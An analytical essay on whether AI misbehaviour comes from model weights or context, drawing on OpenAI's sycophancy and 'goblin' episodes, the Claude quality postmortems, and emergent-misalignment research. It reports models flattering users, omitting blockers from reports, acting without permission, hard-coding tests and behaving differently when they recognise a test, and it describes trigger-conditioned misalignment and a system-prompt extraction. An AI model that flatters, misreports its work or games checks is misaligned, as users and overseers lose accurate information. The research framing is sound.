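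Context may have played a part too. ChatGPT's memory, which is part of the scaffolding, carries details about a user from one conversation to another. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company also noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In the formula's terms, D had moved towards situations in which flattery does more harm. OpenAI gave no figures for either effect, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much each contributed to the shift.

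### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model offline on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. One of the measures in such tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the same kind of feedback had helped train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on that measure.

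Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and several were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI chose the numbers over their impressions and launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The failure is a problem for the behaviour-only view. An A/B test covers the whole product with real users behaving normally, as it should under that view, but this one measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery is pleasant to read. Knowing what had changed in training would have helped OpenAI choose a better measure, because a new reward based on users' approval was a reason to test for flattery and not to rely on approval when judging the result. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, makes a simpler criticism in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, where he says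 that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy".

### A new prompt on Sunday, the old weights on Monday

OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

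The quick fix started an argument about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced it by saying that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt before and after the fix. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first presented the old prompt as the cause. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

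If the line was there before the update, it cannot explain the shift by itself. It could still have contributed, because the new weights may have responded to it more strongly than the old ones did. To find out, OpenAI would have to run both the old and the new weights with and without the line.

The instruction against flattery that OpenAI added on Sunday was worth trying whether the fault lay in the prompt, the weights or both. But what had to happen on Monday depended on the cause. If the old prompt had been the whole cause, replacing it would have fixed the problem, and OpenAI could have kept the update and its improvements. Because the cause was in the weights, the new prompt was a stopgap. The dispute over the cause therefore made a practical difference, so by James's test it was not idle.

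Two researchers Goldman consulted doubted that instructions could solve the problem. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University expected that a full solution would need substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Adler warned that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't strictly teach the model anything, but it could still hide sycophancy from testers. A patched model may stop calling every idea brilliant but still agree with a user's bad plan, which a test for gushing praise would miss.

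It is also unclear how much the rollback fixed. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the sycophantic personality, but the company withdrew only the latest one. If an earlier update had contributed, the restored version kept part of the habit. CNN (2025) reported that after the rollback a journalist asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. ChatGPT offered to explore the idea as a metaphor and said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. One sensible answer is encouraging, but it can't show how often the model still flattered people.

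In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to refine both its training techniques, which shape the model's weights, and its system prompts.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI noticed the flattery within three days, but noticing the goblins took months. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The word "goblin" could still be rare after such a rise, and the company did not find it alarming. Goblins became more common after the release of GPT-5.4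 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* mentions users who complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation".

This time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that if the model were just following an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

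The 175% rise followed GPT-5.1, but these percentages come from the later investigation, after GPT-5.4, so they don't show that Nerdy produced two thirds of the rise. The Nerdy prompt also can't explain the third of mentions that came from responses without it.

So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. It compared answers to the same task because some tasks, such as writing a fairy tale, invite creature words more than others. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

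OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Suppose mentions per thousand answers tripled from 20 to 60 with the prompt and from 0.25 to 0.75 without it. Nerdy accounts for 2.5% of answers, yet about two thirds of the additional mentions would appear there, and someone counting them would suspect the prompt. But the similar proportions suggest that training had strengthened a general tendency in the weights, which the prompt then multiplied. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" this. Training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, would be a firmer test.

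Later stages of training could spread the habit further. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce sample answers. If some of the examples mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to mention them, and the next set of examples contains more of them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and later others with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Experiments with other kinds of narrow training have produced far more harmful behaviour that spread in a similar way.

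### Why retiring the personality was not enough

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. If its users had switched to the ordinary settings and the model had kept mentioning goblins there at the same rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Mentions did become rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

The company also removed the training reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added a prohibition to the instructions that Codex gives the model. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction makes an exception when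 the creature is clearly relevant to the user's request.

The ban is much broader than the habit was. It covers every animal, so a programmer building a website for a zoo has to rely on the exception. The ban is also easy to remove, because OpenAI published a command that lets users start Codex without the lines about goblins.

### Choosing between a prompt, a rollback and new training

Changing the system prompt is the fastest of the three. OpenAI did so on the same Sunday it concluded GPT-4o was misbehaving, and could have reversed the change just as fast. However, an instruction only works in conversations that include it, and the model may not always follow it.

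A rollback replaces the weights in every conversation, but it also discards any improvements in the update and requires an earlier version without the fault. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had a version only days old that was at least less sycophantic. To remove the goblin metaphors in the same way, it would have had to return to a model from before GPT-5.1 and give up several generations of improvements.

Changing the training takes longest, but it can remove a habit from every product that uses the new weights, even if the operator has never heard of the problem. The developer has to know what to change, though. Comparing old and new weights on the same questions could have shown that the goblins came from the model, but not which of its many rewards OpenAI should remove, or that it should search the fine-tuning data for pigeons. To fix the training, OpenAI had to trace the habit to a particular reward,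 not just to the model.

So in both cases OpenAI chose its first remedy based on what it could do in the time available, not on where the behaviour came from. That choice fits the behaviour-only view. The attribution view is better for predicting where each patch would stop working. A habit in the weights should return wherever the instruction that suppresses it is missing, and should remain after the personality in which it was most visible is removed.

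The goblins fit this well. The best evidence is OpenAI's measurement of GPT-5.5, which shows that the habit grew in a model never offered with the Nerdy prompt. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026) collects screenshots in which GPT-5.5 mentions "goblin bandwidth" and recommends camera equipment for a "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode". These are weaker evidence because people post the strangest answers they get and seldom show which instructions the model received. A cleaner test would be to run the same coding tasks in Codex with the ban and again after using the command that removes it, then count the mentions of creatures, but OpenAI reports no such count.

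Somebody with the behaviour-only view could have predicted part of this by counting. If a third of the goblins appear outside Nerdy, retiring Nerdy will leave about a third of them. But those counts give no reason to expect the next model to be worse. Predicting that requires knowing that the reward had affected the weights generally and that the model's own answers were going into its successor's training data. OpenAI worked this out too late to help GPT-5.5, so the episode shows what people could have predicted from the attribution, though nobody did so in advance.

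The flattery case is a weaker test because OpenAI started the rollback within a day of changing the prompt, which left little time to find out where the prompt would have failed.

### Obstacles left out of reports

OpenAI reported a more serious habit in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent might fail to find a file it needs and leave this out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

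Such omissions are harder to catch than stray goblins, which are obvious and harmless, because a user who never hears about the missing file has no reason to check the result. An instruction could again serve as a patch, but companies that rent GPT-6.2 Astra for their own products write their own system prompts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a guide with prompts that these companies can copy. One prompt instructs the model to state its assumptions, and to stop and ask when something blocks its work. That may help with the omissions, but only in products whose developers use it. If the habit is in the weights and the instruction suppresses it, the model should leave out more obstacles in products without the instruction. Operators can check this by running the same tasks with and without it.

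Tests may also make the patch look better than it is. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If the model follows the instruction more carefully when it recognises a test, the patch will work less well for users than it does in tests.

Two months earlier, in September 2026, OpenAI had dealt with a similar fault differently. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users which steps it had and had not taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model also acted without asking permission, for example by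 using external tools. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to reward the correct behaviour through reinforcement learning.

GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reported their work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, keeping only its base model for later versions of GPT-6, but released GPT-6.2 Astra. The source of the fault cannot explain this difference, because in both cases the change came with new weights. A more likely reason is that GPT-6.1 Astra had several faults and failed the company's safety standards, while GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its released predecessor on most tests.

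## The same misbehaviour from fine-tuning and from examples in a prompt

OpenAI never tried to produce the goblins or the flattery with a prompt alone, so neither case shows how a trained habit differs in practice from the same behaviour produced by a prompt. Laboratory work comes closer to making that comparison by studying emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers have produced it by changing a model's weights and, separately, by putting a few examples in the prompt while leaving the weights unchanged.

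### Insecure code

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and several colleagues discovered the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code that hackers could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about subjects other than code. When they told it they were fed up with a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

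Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. Neither set resembles everyday ChatGPT use.

In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Truthful AI's founder, Owain Evans (2025), reports that models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such misbehaviour. In another control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. This control also produced practically no misbehaviour, so the code alone does not explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant slipped the flaws in without being asked, as a malicious assistant would.

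The researchers also trained a version on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger. This model gave a misaligned answer about once in a thousand times without the trigger, but when the trigger was present it misbehaved more often than the model whose training examples all contained insecure code.

Evans suggests that the plain version misbehaves so widely because each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, since a malicious assistant would be more likely to write such code. The model could do well in training by being malicious only about code, but none of the examples show it behaving well elsewhere, so nothing in training limits the change to code.

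### Eight bad answers in a prompt

A model can also pick up a pattern from text in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Nikita Afonin and colleagues with showing that emergent misalignment can arise this way, without any training, and then investigates which part of the prompt is responsible.

Their prompts contained eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, from datasets that other researchers had made for fine-tuning. In one version, each piece appeared as an assistant's answer to a user, and the prompt ended with a space for the next answer. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from documents. After each prompt, they asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. They repeated the experiment with ten different sets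 of examples.

Fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned when the bad advice appeared as documents. The rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for advice about money and 31.6 points higher for advice about sports when the advice appeared as the assistant's own answers. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, when somebody felt isolated after moving abroad, the model advised them to cut off their existing social support.

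The difference is whether the prompt asks the model to continue in the same way. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the documents about money, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same kind of instruction had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice.

The effect of the examples still depends on the model's weights, even though nobody changed them. With examples about money, the gap was only 10.9 points on Grok 4.1, and there was no gap on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

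### How alike the two routes are

Quanta Magazine reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers about 40% of the time. That is close to the rates for Gemini, but the models and questions differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same four models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and gave another copy, with its weights unchanged, a prompt containing eight evil answers. On an evilness scale from 0 to 100, the fine-tuned copies' answers averaged 27.7 and the prompted copies' answers averaged 17.5.

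The fine-tuned and prompted copies also misbehaved on different prompts. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 2,000 test prompts was from the insecure-code examples by comparing the activity that the two produced inside the original model. The fine-tuned copies tended to behave worse the closer a prompt was to their training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evilness. For the prompted copies the average correlation was +0.43, meaning they tended to behave worse on more distant prompts. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from giving a model an evil character through its prompt.

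This comparison does not support such a strong conclusion. It measured each prompt's distance from the insecure code, which the prompted copies had never seen, so there was little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on that distance. A fairer test would measure how far each prompt is from the eight evil answers. The result for the fine-tuned copies is still useful. The distances come from the original model, so a developer who has the training data can predict before fine-tuning which prompts will bring out the worst answers.

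Other research suggests that both routes draw on something the model learned in pre-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for features inside GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misbehave without fine-tuning, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature is also strongly active when users try to get round a model's rules by asking the model to play a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result. Blocking a set of persona directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced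 misbehaviour rates of up to 45.4%.

Li and colleagues doubt that there is one such persona. They found an internal direction associated with misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the copy's misbehaviour rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Even if there are several personas, the results make it hard to attribute the prompted misbehaviour to the context alone. The eight examples probably bring out something that was already in the weights.

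### An instruction that changes what the weights learn

Context present during training can also permanently affect the weights. In October 2025, two groups published inoculation prompting, a technique that uses this effect. The training examples include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the trainer removes that instruction after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and then removed it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They did the same with insecure code, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model still wrote insecure code but showed almost no broad misbehaviour.

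In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method against cheating by training a small model on programming solutions that pass a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts included an instruction that the code should "only work on the provided test case", the model later cheated less and solved more problems properly. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The instructions that best provoked the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it best afterwards. But the method can be fragile. In an experiment on sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if …" made the instruction much less effective.

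Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to correct. If a model gives probability p to the next token in a training example, the usual method raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose an insecure line of code has a probability of 2% normally and 60% after an instruction to be evil. The increase is then proportional to 0.40 instead of 0.98. The same reasoning would explain the teaching control, since insecure code is also more probable when the user has asked for it.

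So two models trained on exactly the same answers can end up with different weights because of an instruction used only during training. As with the goblins, tracing a later fault to "the weights" would not be enough to prevent it next time.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A model trained in this way may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. It also answered normally when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

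They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% with a system prompt to write answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with that system prompt. In the terms of the worked example, the new weights alone add at most 0.4 points and the new prompt alone adds nothing, so at least 24.6 of the 25 points come from the interaction between the two.

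The teaching control had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the original data and put the test questions inside a prompt about preparing materials for a class. With that prompt, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when they asked the same questions plainly. On GPT-4o, the rate with the prompt was only 0.3%.

Inoculation can also leave cues that trigger the behaviour. In one experiment, the training data included 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. With the original instruction they nearly always did, and many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied widely between training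 runs, and a differently worded inoculation left far fewer cues. Training a model on its own answers also helped in some cases but did not remove the problem.

### After the conversation ends

The most obvious practical difference between the two routes is how long the misbehaviour lasts. If it comes from eight bad examples in a conversation, a user can clear that conversation and the next one will start without them. A fine-tuned model starts every conversation with the altered weights. However, if the examples are in the system prompt, the assistant's memory or a library of sample answers that the software adds to each request, clearing the conversation does not remove them.

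The altered weights also affect every product that uses them, though not equally. A model trained partly on insecure code could seem harmless in a travel app but misbehave often in a coding tool. Bad examples in a prompt affect only the products that use that prompt, and only if the model is susceptible.

Removing the examples takes almost no effort once somebody has found them. Labelling them may even be enough. In one test by Liu and colleagues, prompts that told Gemini to continue in the style of bad advice produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. After the researchers added a system message marking the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any version of the test was misaligned.

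Retraining can also take surprisingly few examples. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misbehaviour from 17.7% to 0.1%. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls this "emergent re-alignment". *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar experiment that alternated between good and bad training data. Forty good examples sharply reduced misbehaviour, but it rose sharply again as soon as training on bad data resumed.

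These repairs may be incomplete, because they were tested on questions that did not look like coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar GPT-4o model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The second round of training greatly reduced the misalignment, and the model passed the usual tests. But with the Python system prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the prompt.

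Someone who reads a random sample of real conversations could easily miss such a fault. If the cue appears in 1% of conversations and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those, the overall rate is 0.25%, and a reader of 300 conversations has a 47% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Misbehaviour caused by examples in a prompt can be just as rare, but anyone who finds a case can see the examples in the record if the operator kept the full prompt, whereas no transcript shows what was in the training data.

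Looking inside the model may help detect harmful changes to its weights. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, while behavioural tests showed misalignment only at higher proportions. This is evidence that the feature can give a useful early warning, but it comes from one model, and researchers had already linked the feature to this kind of misbehaviour. The method may not work for a fault that nobody has seen before.

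### Two assistants that behave alike

The behaviour-only view is strongest when two systems behave identically. Suppose the shop has two support assistants, one running on weights fine-tuned on bad advice and the other on the original weights with eight bad examples fixed in its system prompt. If both give every possible answer with the same probability in every situation that arises at the shop, the shop has as much reason to switch off one as the other.

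Knowing the source of the fault would still help the shop decide what to do next. Deleting the eight examples would fix the second assistant but not the first, which never had them. If the shop wants to use the same model for its accounts, it should reject the fine-tuned weights, but as far as this fault is concerned, it can safely reuse the original weights without the examples.

Someone who holds the behaviour-only view can reply that these are also facts about behaviour. The shop can test the assistant without its examples, test the same model in the accounts department, and count the bad answers in both situations. On this view, it doesn't need to decide whether the misbehaviour comes from the model or from its context.

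This reply is correct but incomplete. People can observe persistence from outside and test it without a theory of personas. But a team that deletes the examples, keeps the weights and counts the bad answers again is running the experiment needed to attribute the behaviour to the model or to its context. If the bad answers stop, the team has learned that they depended on the examples, and the two views differ only over what to call that result.

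The reply also leaves open which new situations to sample, and there are too many to try them all. Ten features that a prompt can either have or lack give 1,024 combinations. Dubiński and colleagues tried fishing trips and Python strings because they knew what was in the training data. Someone without that knowledge who sampled at random might have taken a long time to find either.

Knowing where the misbehaviour came from can also make some sampling unnecessary. If the shop confirms that the second assistant has the same weights as the original model, every earlier test of that model still applies once it removes the examples from the prompt. The shop would have to repeat those tests on the fine-tuned model.

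Still, knowing the source of any change did not reveal the misbehaviour in the teaching control. The researchers had chosen every training example themselves and knew that any change had to come from those examples, yet in early 2025 they reported practically no misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues published the 7.1% rate in April 2026, after asking the same questions in a different format.

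## Claude's quality declines in 2025 and 2026: what a drift monitor should track

Users noticed in 2025 and again in 2026 that Claude had got worse, and both times its developer, Anthropic, traced the decline to the context rather than the weights. Anthropic had to work backwards from complaints to a cause, as companies that run models for the public often do. Researchers who fine-tune a model on insecure code, by contrast, know what they changed before they look for its effects.

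### Three faults in the serving stack

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so the same weights can reach users through several serving stacks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally misdirected more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

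About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The chances were not independent, because follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Some people therefore got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

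The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third fault also affected how the servers picked tokens. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97% after "The capital of France is". If that token is missing, the server has to choose among tokens that share the remaining 3%. The same prompt could work on one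 request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together.

Engineers had run into a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed a mismatch in numerical precision that they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. But the mismatch was only part of the cause. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler error, so users would have been better off if the engineers had left the workaround in place.

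Anthropic arrived at the full account in stages. In an early notice, which Willison reproduced, it attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Claude Opus 4.1 to one software rollout. In September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, listed two separate issues, and the final report described three.

Engineers made all the repairs to the serving stack, and retraining Claude would not have fixed any of the faults. The evidence for the compiler error is good, because engineers had a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution. A repair that is easy to make and reverse can be worth making before anyone has confirmed the cause.

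### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a release to a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, it may still reach the right answer after one wrong token in the middle of a calculation.

The evaluations were also noisy. If a test has 1,000 questions and Claude normally gets 80% right, chance alone makes the score vary by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation) from run to run. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and Claude failed every one of them, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points.

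A test also has to take the same route as users' requests, or it will miss routing faults. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but it planned to run them continuously on its production systems only after this episode. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so the engineers lacked examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change made that day.

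### Three changes to Claude Code

The second decline affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces it to three changes and finds that the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was unaffected.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change the wrong trade-off.

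The next change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can use it later. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but it went on deleting all but the latest block at every turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

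The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. The company describes resumed sessions as a corner case, but some users resume sessions often. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on one computer and estimated spending more time in them than in new sessions. One heavy user is not a representative sample, but Anthropic could have counted resumed sessions and tested them in proportion to their use.

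The third change was a line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, and Anthropic was using training, prompts and product design to restrain it. The new line limited Claude to 25 words between uses of tools, and to 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

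This kind of test was necessary because Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the instruction. Anyone who switched models that day got new weights and a new prompt together, so comparing their results before and after could not separate their effects. Anthropic adds that the instruction reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes.

The attribution was useful outside the company. The API was unaffected, so businesses that had built their own products on the same models had nothing to repair. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an Anthropic account's summary that "the models themselves didn't regress". That is true of the weights, but people who used the models through Claude Code still experienced the decline.

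The explanation also came late. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that many customers suspected the company of saving computing power, and that its early statements implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denies deliberately making its models worse, but it did deliberately choose the lower effort setting, which made the product worse without changing the model.

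### From lost quality to safety

Both of Anthropic's reports describe losses of quality, and neither describes Claude becoming more willing to cause harm. But the same kinds of fault could affect safety, because a model's results on safety tests also depend on the context in which it runs.

Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to the token that would begin a refusal. If a server drops that token, the answer has to begin some other way, and the model may go on to comply. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may no longer have its reason for leaving a folder alone. A 100-word limit leaves less room to mention that a file is missing, so a model may leave that out, which is the kind of omission OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra. These are only possibilities, and Anthropic reports no such cases.

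Worse code is a more direct risk. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. He warned that inexperienced programmers would not catch the flaws. But Veracode, another security firm, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

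Both findings could be right. Veracode compared different models on a fixed set of tasks, and if it sent those tasks through the API, the faults in Claude Code could not have affected its results. The 47% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how TrustedSec combined its measures.

### Fixed prompts on a schedule

A drift monitor can track the answers to a fixed set of prompts, the mix of things users send, or the rate of bad outcomes in live use. Fixed prompts keep the input the same, so any lasting change in the answers must come from the weights, the serving stack or the scaffolding. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example of this approach, repeatedly put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some daily and some monthly, to record how its answers changed, but not why.

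The best-known study of this kind is easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime and told to think step by step, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% accuracy to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

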